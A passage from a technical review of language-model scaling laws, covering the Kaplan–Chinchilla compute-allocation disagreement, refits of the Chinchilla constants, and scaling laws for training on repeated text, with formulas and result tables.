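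Parameter counting also affects the recommended model size for a given amount of compute. In the 2022 law, the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). When embeddings make up most of a model, total parameters grow only as the cube root of the non-embedding parameters N, so α effectively becomes α/3 and the exponent rises. With refitted 2022 constants, the exponent is 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. On their artificial curves, Pearce and Song obtained 0.74 with the original 2022 constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 2020 value of 0.73.

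"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" tests this argument with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, trained on a corpus of books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. The models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, but both figures come from the same runs, so only the counting can explain the difference.

### Reproducing the 2020 result on fresh text

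Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on OpenWebText2, which resembles WebText2 and has about 30 billion tokens, and on RefinedWeb, which has about 600 billion. They first imitated the 2020 recipe, then corrected one feature at a time and measured how fast the best model size grew with compute.

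| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 recipe | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output-layer compute also counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also matched to model size | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned batch size and learning rate, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting figures correspond to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for the effects of a large batch size. Their better-known figure of 0.73 includes that adjustment. Porian and colleagues also reproduced this figure closely, getting 0.717 when they used tuned settings but restored the original compute count and warmup.

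The output layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, had the largest effect. It accounts for 94% of the compute in the smallest model and 8% in the largest. The 2020 count left it out, so small models appeared to use far less compute than they did. Small models therefore appeared best at low compute budgets, and the best size seemed to increase steeply with compute.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) rises from near zero to its full value. In the 2020 study, warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Porian and colleagues found that this was longer than the entire ideal training run for some small models. Those models needed extra tokens to get past warmup, which again lowered the best model size at low compute budgets. Setting warmup to one token per parameter solved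 the problem.

The remaining gap came from settings that suited only large models. With a batch of 524,288 tokens, a small model's ideal run lasts just a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.5.

Porian and colleagues tuned these settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 study recommends, which could have favoured the 2022 answer. They considered this possibility and judged the effect small. The result on OpenWebText2 supports them a little, since they did all the tuning on RefinedWeb. The corrections are cumulative, so the drop at each row depends on the order in which they were applied. The table therefore can't establish that output-layer compute matters exactly twice as much as tuning.

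### Checkpoints from the middle of a schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. While the rate is high, each update overshoots slightly and the parameters keep jumping around a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and the loss drops. The rate is still fairly high in the middle of a long run, so a checkpoint taken there has a higher loss than a shorter run planned to end at the same step.

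The 2020 schedule lowered the learning rate over about 131 billion tokens, so at a 10-billion-token checkpoint less than 1.5% of the decay had happened. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, using such checkpoints makes short training look worse than it is, and so makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that performance was clearly worse when the planned learning-rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. It also took the lowest loss at each level of compute across all its training curves, and every one of those points fell in the last 15% of a run.

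The schedule has a much weaker effect on the compute advice. In the runs of Porian and colleagues, matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached about 0.5 with a constant learning rate. In Pearce and Song's runs, the exponent rose from 0.46 with a single schedule per model size to 0.49 with six schedules of different lengths, whereas the explanation predicts a fall. Their models were very small, but both groups agree that the schedule is not the main cause.

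Unfinished training biases the allocation only when the recipe hurts small models or short runs more than others, as the long warmup did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the 2020 advice to early, non-converged training dynamics, but the 2022 runs did not converge either, and most of Porian and colleagues' measurements, including those that gave 0.5, came from points partway through longer runs.

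Mid-schedule checkpoints can still distort a fitted loss exponent, but only if their loss is too high by a percentage that varies with model size. If the excess were 1% at 10 million parameters and 4% at one billion, the apparent exponent would fall by 0.006, for example from 0.076 to 0.070. The excess plausibly does grow with model size, since Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay helped more as compute grew. On a plot, the resulting bend would look just like the effect of a mild shortage of text. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 is fairly safe from this problem because it came from long runs that had finished or nearly finished their schedules.

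### Refitting the 2022 runs

The 2022 constants also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 245 of the original measurements from a figure in the 2022 paper. Each run was a coloured dot in a vector image, so they could read model size and compute from the dot's position and loss, to within about 0.01, from its colour. They dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and refitted the formula to the remaining 240.

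| Constant | Published in 2022, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The model-size exponent moved by less than half its standard error, but the floor and the data exponent changed significantly. Besiroglu and colleagues trace the change to a fault in the fitting, which the original researchers confirmed. The original fit averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the result was so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best constants. Rounding made the published constants fit the runs even worse. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

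The fitting fault also explains why the 2022 study's confidence interval for the allocation exponent was so narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 runs. Their refit gives an exponent of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02, in line with the other two methods. It also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70.

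So the refit removes an inconsistency within the 2022 study but doesn't resolve its disagreement with the 2020 study. It also changes the infinite-data limit. For a model with 10 billion parameters and unlimited text, the published constants give a loss of 1.86 and the refit gives 1.98, although both were fitted to essentially the same runs.

Even a careful fit may not determine the constants well enough for long forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed 2022 data, using the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best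 possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75. If two published laws differ beyond the range of their runs, that is therefore weak evidence that the models or the text differed.

### Final checkpoints, mid-training checkpoints and missing details

A researcher fitting a scaling law must also decide which losses to include. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) compared the options on their own models, which had 12 million to one billion parameters, and on Porian and colleagues' runs. They fitted the 2022 formula to only the final checkpoint of each run, to all checkpoints saved during training, and to the checkpoints left after discarding the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run.

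Including mid-training checkpoints sometimes gave a more stable fit that was closer to the published 2022 law, but the effect was unreliable and depended on other choices, such as the starting values for the fit. Checkpoints add many data points for little extra compute, which makes the fitted constants more stable. But points from the same run share its learning rate, random seed and any flaw in its recipe, so they carry less independent information than the same number of separate runs. If the learning rate decays, their losses are also too high, for the reason above.

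The survey part of *(Mis)Fitting* covers 51 papers on scaling laws. Readers often cannot tell which choices a study made:

| Detail | Papers that report it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the law | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models, including which checkpoints | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

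Twenty-two papers do not make clear whether their losses come from final checkpoints, and 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. The choice of counting method contributed more than any other to the difference between the 2020 and 2022 recommendations.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer also tested how counting embeddings affects the fitted law. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count changed the law substantially on Porian and colleagues' runs, and increasingly so with scale, while leaving them out of the compute count had very little effect. This is somewhat at odds with Porian and colleagues' emphasis on output-layer compute. However, Porian's group used one number for both model size and compute per token, so their correction changed both at once and their experiment could not separate the two effects.

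The survey's attempt to refit the 2020 joint law failed because the fit always implied that the best number of training tokens was one. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer suggest the cause was that the 2020 paper reported too few details of its procedure. Another possible cause is that the survey prints the 2020 formula with both fractions upside down. In that version, any constants that make the predicted loss fall as model size and text increase also put the best allocation at one extreme or the other. The inversion may be only a misprint, but if the fitting code contains the same error, the failure is no evidence against the 2020 law.

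### Was finite data the cause?

The strongest evidence against repeated data as the cause of the disagreement is the reproduction by Porian and colleagues. Their corpora were large enough for every run to use fresh text, though software faults caused some limited repetition. The 2020 recipe still gave an exponent above 0.8, and correcting the recipe brought it to 0.5 on the same text. The 2020 compute advice therefore does not depend on repeated data, and the runs behind it probably had not yet repeated any. At compute budgets similar to those of 2020, the best training length in the reproduction never exceeded 10 billion tokens, less than half of WebText2.

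The 2020 joint law is the only formula in that study with a term for limited text. If every run makes the same number of passes over its text, minimising the loss under this law for a fixed amount of compute makes the best model size grow as compute to the power 0.58, which is closer to the 2022 exponent of 0.50 than to the 2020 exponent of 0.73. The 0.73 came from curves of loss against compute, which were affected by the warmup, the batch size and the missing output layer.

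Limited text lowered the 2020 model-size exponent only slightly. Under the joint law, the finite size of WebText2 lowers the local slope at one billion parameters from 0.076 to 0.062. The gap between 0.076 and 0.34 is almost twenty times as large, and the floor and the parameter count account for most of it.

Repetition could still explain one smaller discrepancy. In its own study of compute allocation, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, higher than on its main dataset, and credited the better quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same corpus and conjecture that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of its 30 billion tokens. A model learns less from text it has already seen, so repetition shifts the best use of extra compute towards a larger model and raises the exponent. A long warmup or an uncounted output layer also raises the exponent,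 so the cause cannot be identified from the exponent alone. Testing the conjecture would require repeating DeepSeek's longest runs with the same recipe on enough similar text to avoid a second pass.

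## Scaling laws for repeated text

Developers repeat text because good text is scarce, and in some languages the shortage is already a concern. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content and that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the total stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

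*Pre-training under infinite compute* puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the 2022 law, four times the compute means about twice as many tokens processed. Once runs use all the available text, the number of passes therefore nearly doubles each year, reaching almost four after two years and about 14 after four.

The 2022 law cannot represent those extra passes because it treats every processed token as new. Two groups have extended it to repeated text. When a large model is trained on a small corpus, the loss levels off under one group's formula but can rise under the other's.

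### Discounting repeated tokens

For the 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to nine billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. At a fixed compute budget, training for up to about four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as training on fresh text. Further passes lowered the loss meaningfully until about the sixteenth and stopped helping at around the fortieth.

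They built this into the 2022 law by replacing the token count with a smaller number, the effective data:

U_eff = U × [1 + r_U × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r_U))]

R is the number of passes, and r_U is a fitted constant, which they estimated at about 15. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues explain in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that the formula approximates a series in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. With r_U at 15, that fraction is about 6%. Four passes then count as 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 passes as 10.5 and 40 passes as 14.9, with an upper limit of 16 for any number of passes.

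The discount explains why four passes over the same text raise the loss so little. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the 2022 runs, four passes over 25 billion tokens give a loss only 0.005 nats higher than one pass over 100 billion fresh tokens. This difference is well below the run-to-run variation that Kaplan and colleagues reported. With 16 passes over 6.25 billion tokens, it grows to 0.033 nats.

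Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters, on the reasoning that a model can be too large for its text. Let N_opt be the model size that the 2022 law recommends for U unique tokens. For models larger than that, they replaced N with

N_eff = N_opt × [1 + r_N × (1 − e^(−(N/N_opt − 1)/r_N))]

With a fitted r_N of 5.3, a model ten times the recommended size counts as 5.3 times that size, and an infinitely large one counts as only 6.3 times.

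The predicted loss is the 2022 formula with the two effective quantities put in:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / U_eff^β

More passes always raise U_eff and more parameters always raise N_eff, so the predicted loss can only fall. In a fixed-data sweep, it flattens towards a limit. In real runs, however, the loss sometimes rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* points out that Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the law. Removing them is defensible if the aim is to describe the range in which repetition helps. But the fit then contains little information about where that range ends, and a forecast for a large model on scarce text will be too optimistic. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, call the assumption that loss never rises a flaw in the formula.

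### A penalty for overfitting

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) kept the runs that overfitted and added a term for them. They trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters on 50 million to six billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered crawl of the web, with up to 16 passes. The runs with repeated data stop at 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens, and they used larger models and corpora only in single-pass runs. All losses come from the final checkpoint, with no early stopping.

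They fitted the law in two stages. They fitted the 2022 formula to the 60 single-pass runs and froze its five constants. Then they used it to predict the repeated runs as if every repeated token were fresh, and examined how far the actual losses exceeded the predictions. The excess grew faster than the number of extra passes. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. Their simplest formula for it has one new constant, P:

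L = E + A / N^α + B / (R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

In this law, repeated tokens shrink the data term as much as new tokens would, but each pass after the first adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. The fitted penalty coefficient P is 0.023, so a model with one parameter per unique token has 0.023 nats added to its loss for each extra pass. With a single pass, the penalty is zero and the formula is the same as the 2022 law.

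A two-constant version raises N/U to a power κ. The four-constant version is

penalty = P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Because δ is above 1, each extra pass does more damage than the last. For a model with 250 million parameters and eight passes over 200 million tokens, this version gives a penalty of 0.135 nats, while the one-constant version gives 0.20.

### Where loss starts to rise with size

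In a fixed-data sweep with a fixed number of passes, only the size term and the penalty change with N. The size term falls ever more slowly as the model grows, while the penalty rises steadily. If N grows by 1%, the size term A/N^α falls by α percent of itself and the penalty rises by 1% of itself. The loss therefore stops falling when

α × A / N^α = P × (R − 1) × N / U

Solving for N gives the model size at the bottom of the curve:

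N_turn = [α × A × U / (P × (R − 1))]^(1/(1+α))

Lovelace and colleagues found A = 217 and α = 0.30 in the single-pass fit, so the outer power is 0.77. Ten times as much unique text moves the turning point to a model about six times larger. Doubling the number of extra passes moves the turning point to a model about 1.7 times smaller. The same steps with the four-constant penalty give a similar formula, and the table compares the two.

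| Passes | 200 million tokens, one constant | 200 million tokens, four constants | 800 million tokens, one constant | 800 million tokens, four constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 4 | 0.47 billion | 0.62 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 8 | 0.25 billion | 0.26 billion | 0.71 billion | 0.54 billion |
| 16 | 0.14 billion | 0.12 billion | 0.40 billion | 0.25 billion |

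Only the sizes up to about 0.5 billion fall within the range of the repeated runs, and within that range the two versions differ by less than a factor of two. They diverge for larger corpora because the turning size grows as U^0.77 in one version and U^0.52 in the other.

The slope on log-log axes follows from the same two terms:

apparent exponent = [α × A / N^α − P × (R − 1) × N / U] / L

With four passes over 200 million tokens, the slope of loss against model size, counted as positive when loss falls, is 0.064 at 100 million parameters, zero at 470 million and −0.064 at one billion. A straight line through the losses at 100 million and one billion parameters has a slope of 0.015, which fits no part of the curve well. The joint law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to subsets of WebText2 also gives a slope that shrinks to zero, but that slope cannot become negative. Their law describes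 the lowest loss in each run, whereas the penalty for repetition describes the loss at the end. If unique text grew in proportion to model size, the penalty would stay constant and loss would no longer start rising as models grew.

A rough check comes from the upturn that *Pre-training under infinite compute* found between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 million tokens of a different web corpus and with the number of passes tuned for each size. Setting the slope of the one-constant law with respect to R to zero gives the best number of passes for a given model:

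R_best = [β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With the constants from the FineWeb runs (B = 4,964 and β = 0.43), the best number of passes is about 4.5 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. The larger model still has a loss 0.10 nats higher. The law therefore ranks the two models correctly even though they were not used to fit it, but the losses are not comparable across the corpora.

The penalty also gives another estimate of how much repetition affected the 2020 exponent. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 5.9 passes over WebText2's 22 billion training tokens, the one-constant version gives a penalty of 0.008 nats and the four-constant version gives 0.015. Those penalties would lower the local slope by 0.003 to 0.009. This estimate is rough because it extends the law to a different recipe and a corpus 28 times larger than any that Lovelace and colleagues repeated. Still,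 it supports the view that repeating WebText2 had little effect on the fitted exponent of 0.076.

### How well the penalty fits

Lovelace and colleagues compared the laws by R², the share of variation in the measured losses that a fit explains. They used their own runs and those Muennighoff and colleagues published, this time keeping every run of up to 64 passes. The table gives R² for the multi-pass runs alone.

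| Law | Constants fitted to repetition | FineWeb runs | 2023 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Effective data and parameters | 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Penalty, one constant | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, two constants | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Penalty, four constants | 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The fairest comparison is between the one-constant penalty and the effective-data law, which also has one constant. The penalty fits the new runs far better and the old ones clearly better, partly because the test includes heavy overfitting, which the effective-data law cannot represent by construction.

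The 2023 runs are a good test of the penalty's shape, because Lovelace and colleagues developed it without them. They do not test its constants, which the group refitted to those runs. The constants changed a great deal, with P falling from 0.023 to 0.0029. With the refitted constants, the turn for four passes over 200 million tokens comes at about 2.4 billion parameters, five times the size that the FineWeb constants give. The cause of the change is unclear because the two sets of runs used different architectures, tokenizers and text. Changing only the text, by repeating the sweep on the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu, changed P by just 5%.

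Some claims about the exponents are also weaker than they look. Lovelace and colleagues say that the penalty grows faster than in proportion to N/U, since κ is above 1. But in the two-constant fit to their standard runs, κ is 1.05 with an uncertainty of 0.19. In the 2023 runs it is 0.58, and the exponent on extra passes falls from 1.68 to 1.04. Both sets of runs fit a penalty that grows with model size and repetition and shrinks with unique text, but how fast it grows appears to depend on the set-up.

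### Training the models each law recommends

A law can fit past runs and still predict the best settings for new runs poorly, so Lovelace and colleagues tested those predictions. They fixed the amount of unique text and the compute, solved each law for the best model size and number of passes, and trained a model with those settings. They used the four-constant version of their own law. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the table converts it to loss in nats.

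| Unique tokens and arithmetic operations | 2022 law | Effective data and parameters | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million parameters, 12 passes: 3.23 | 500 million, 7 passes: 3.17 | 700 million, 5 passes: 3.13 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 passes: 2.94 | 550 million, 6 passes: 2.93 | 700 million, 5 passes: 2.92 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 passes: 3.02 | 950 million, 7 passes: 2.96 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 2.88 |

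The penalty law's choice had the lowest loss every time, and it also had the best average performance across 19 language tasks. In the middle row, its loss was only about 0.01 nats lower than that of the effective-data law's choice. The difference may still be real, because the losses changed by about 0.002 nats or less when Lovelace and colleagues retrained two of the 700-million-parameter configurations.

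The two rows with 500 million tokens show the damage from repetition most directly. Doubling the compute worsened the models recommended by both the 2022 law and the effective-data law. A model with 700 million parameters reached a loss of 2.92 nats after five passes and 3.02 nats after ten passes over the same amount of text.

As compute grows, the best allocation under the penalty law eventually shifts to larger models and fewer passes. This is consistent with the upturn in loss with model size, which applies at a fixed number of passes. Training a larger model for fewer passes can avoid most of the penalty. A single pass incurs no penalty, so the law never predicts an upturn for one pass over a small corpus, however large the model.

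This approach has limits. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues trained the models the law recommended at three compute budgets: 350 million parameters with six passes over the data, 700 million with five, and three billion with two. The losses were 3.15, 3.13 and 3.14, so more than tripling the compute barely reduced the loss. With 500 million tokens, the model recommended for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations had five billion parameters and a loss of 2.90, slightly worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model trained with two-thirds of the compute. The three- and five-billion-parameter models are far outside the range of the fit, and the law evidently overstates how much such models can learn from so little text.

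### A borrowed baseline

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, recommending smaller models and more passes when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants used in the 2023 law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the five constants of the 2022 formula from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements on C4, instead of fitting them to their own runs. Muennighoff's and Hoffmann's groups both trained on C4, but their tokenizers, preprocessing and training code differed.

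The 29 single-pass runs from the 2023 study involve no repetition, so the 2022 formula should describe them well. Its R² on these runs was 0.711 with the borrowed constants and 0.989 after refitting. The discounts for repetition and size had been making up for a poor baseline. On all 182 runs that passed the original outlier filter, adding both discounts raised R² from 0.445 to 0.791 with the borrowed constants, but only from 0.861 to 0.931 with the refitted ones.

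The refit also raised the constant r_N from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount on parameters. A model ten times the recommended size then counts as almost exactly ten times that size. As a result, the optimum under the effective-data law shifts to larger models and fewer passes, in agreement with the penalty law.

These results weaken the 2023 law as a measurement of how limited text flattens the model-size line. The ceiling of 6.3 times the recommended size came largely from the borrowed constants. The refit doesn't establish that extra parameters are harmless either, since the 182 runs exclude most of those that overfitted. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same law to their own runs, including the overfitted ones, r_N again became enormous. The formula can make the loss level off but not rise, so discounting extra parameters does little to improve the fit when losses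 rise.

### Regularisation moves the turn

The harm from repeated text also depends on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues trained the grid again, changing only the weight decay. Raising it from the common setting of 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty constant P by about 70%. The table gives the fitted constants for four settings and two quantities calculated from them: the loss of a 500-million-parameter model after one pass over 1.5 billion tokens, and the model size at which loss starts to rise after four passes over 200 million tokens.

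| Weight decay | P | Fitted floor E | Single-pass loss | Size at the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 | 2.97 | 0.47 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 | 2.97 | 0.76 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 | 3.03 | 1.3 billion |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 | 3.47 | 6.6 billion |

Stronger weight decay moves the turn to larger models but raises the loss on fresh text, a little at 1.0 and a great deal at 3.0. The best setting therefore depends on how scarce the text is and how much compute is available. By the four-constant law, a weight decay of 1.0 starts to give a lower loss than 0.5 at about 10¹⁸ operations with 100 million unique tokens, but only at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ with 400 million. Trained models followed the general pattern. On 250 million tokens, models with weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 ended within 0.02 nats of each other near the predicted crossover. At about three times that compute,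 the loss was 3.01 with a weight decay of 1.0 and 3.14 with 0.1.

The fitted floor E in the table rises by almost a nat as weight decay increases, although the text is the same. The entropy of text cannot depend on an optimiser setting, so E is at least partly a property of the training recipe. This is another reason to doubt that E measures the unpredictability of language.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* goes further and tunes weight decay, learning rate and passes together for each model size. On 200 million tokens, the best weight decay was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger. With these settings the loss fell at every step up in size, and the Stanford researchers who ran the study fitted it with

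L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions. They note that an exponent of 1.02 is far above the 0.34 of the 2022 law, and suggest that better use of the text makes extra parameters pay off faster.

The exponent may come more from the fitted floor than from the recipe. The formula gives losses of about 3.78 at the smallest size and 3.47 at the largest, and a pure power law through those two points has an exponent of only 0.04. A fit with a free floor can turn the flattening caused by scarce text into a large exponent, as it did for losses calculated from the 2020 joint law with a similar amount of text. The researchers also fitted three constants to only four model sizes, which leaves little room to detect a wrong formula.

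It is also unclear whether tuning removed the upturn or only moved it to larger models. The penalty fitted at a weight decay of 3.0 predicts an upturn at about 3.6 billion parameters for eight passes over 200 million tokens. The largest tuned model had 1.4 billion, so its results are consistent with either possibility. The comparison is rough because the tuned models also used a higher learning rate, which strengthens the effect of weight decay at each step. Tuning the ridge penalty does eliminate the peak in the solvable regression models, which supports the view that tuning removed the upturn.

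The same study reached a lower loss with the same 200 million tokens by ensembling, which means training several models independently and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single tuned model of any size. Making both the models and the ensemble larger gave an estimated limit of 3.17. By the study's estimate, the standard recipe would need 2.3 times as much text to match the tuned single model's limit and 5.2 times as much to match the large ensemble's.

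Extrapolation suggests that the advantage shrinks when text is plentiful. The researchers repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted each recipe's best loss against the amount of text. The fits gave all three recipes similar floors with unlimited text, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. This is some evidence that the recipe affects the loss on a fixed corpus much more than it affects the infinite-data limit. The result fits poorly with the rising floors in the weight-decay table, probably because Lovelace and colleagues applied each weight decay to models of every size, including many with ample text, for which it was too strong.

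Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, tolerate far more repetition. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated r_U at about 500 for these models, although Ni and colleagues found that the models' loss also eventually starts to rise.

Fresh text from another source can have a similar effect to weight decay. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. In the main experiments, the scarce text was 50 million to one billion tokens of German, and the plentiful text was English web pages that never repeated. The best number of passes over the German text for German loss grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers attribute this to the steady supply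 of new English tokens, which keeps the model learning while the German text repeats.

Larger models overfitted the German text sooner and did best with fewer passes, as a penalty proportional to N/U would imply. Sedova and colleagues write that the number of passes alone determines when overfitting begins. That seems inconsistent with their own results on model size and with the penalty fits, in which the same number of passes does more harm to a bigger model on a smaller corpus.

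When a quality filter limits the available text, developers can also relax the filter. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web corpus, about 26 million tokens, with larger sets that included somewhat lower-quality pages. After 30 billion processed tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile. They measured both losses on the high-quality text that defined the filter, so the larger set gave a lower loss even on the kind of text that the top 1% was meant to match.

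## Larger models on the same text or on more text

The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to repeated text implies that repetition harms a larger model more unless its training text also grows. Chai and Xiong tested this by training models under several designs. Their results help explain why Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over the same text did almost no harm, while others found that repetition harmed larger models more.

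### What repetition gains and what it costs

Chai and Xiong compare each run that repeats text with two single-pass runs of the same model size. For a run that makes four passes over one billion tokens, the first baseline is one pass over the same billion tokens, which shows how much the extra passes help. The second is one pass over four billion fresh tokens, which shows how much worse repeated text is than new text at equal compute. The repeated run can easily do better than the first baseline and worse than the second, so researchers who choose different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about repetition.

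The main grid has 175 runs, which combine five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, seven training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes. All the runs use web text from Common Crawl. Chai and Xiong report loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text in bits divided by its length in bytes. Multiplying by 0.69 and by the number of bytes per token converts it to nats per token.

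The gain shrinks with each pass. On average, a repeated token is worth half a fresh one after about

2.7 × (T/N)^0.24

passes. That is four to five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and ten to twelve at 300, and model size hardly matters.

The cost at equal compute follows a single variable:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

In this formula N includes embeddings, which make up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest. Chai and Xiong found a separate effect of model size when they left embeddings out, but it nearly disappeared when they included them. The fit covers the 113 repeated runs whose excess was above 0.002 bits per byte, which is roughly the noise between runs.

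The exponent is close to 1, so this is nearly the one-constant penalty that Lovelace and colleagues found with different models and text. The variable z seems to carry over between set-ups better than the fitted constants do. At about four bytes per token, the coefficient here is 0.06 nats, compared with 0.023 in the FineWeb runs. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, which may account for part of the gap. In another of their sweeps, on mixed text, the exponent was 0.88 and the penalty for larger models was smaller than z alone would imply.

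Chai and Xiong also tested z against effective-data laws. They added a z term to the Chinchilla law and fitted the whole formula to all 175 runs. The fit had an exponent of 1.25 on z and a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data law. Effective-data laws cannot predict a loss above that of a single pass. However, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that had a measured single pass for comparison ended above it, by as much as 3.2 bits per byte.

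### The same text for every model

When U is fixed, z grows in proportion to model size. To test this case, Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same one billion tokens, with a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each number of passes. As model size rose from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, the best number of passes fell from about 15 to 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6. The three smallest models showed no clear upturn in loss even after 64 passes.

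Their published losses also give the slope of loss against model size for each number of passes. The table shows losses in bits per byte. The last row is the slope of a straight line on log-log axes from the smallest to the largest of these models, with the sign reversed so that it is positive when loss falls with size.

| Parameters | 1 pass | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
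| 127 million | 1.106 | 1.032 | 1.018 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 1.084 | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 1.095 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.025 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 |
| Slope | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.003 | −0.053 | −0.152 |

Every column uses the same corpus and models, but the slope ranges from clearly positive to strongly negative. The slope in the single-pass column is shallow because one pass gives the 2-billion-parameter model only half a token per parameter, so its training has barely begun.

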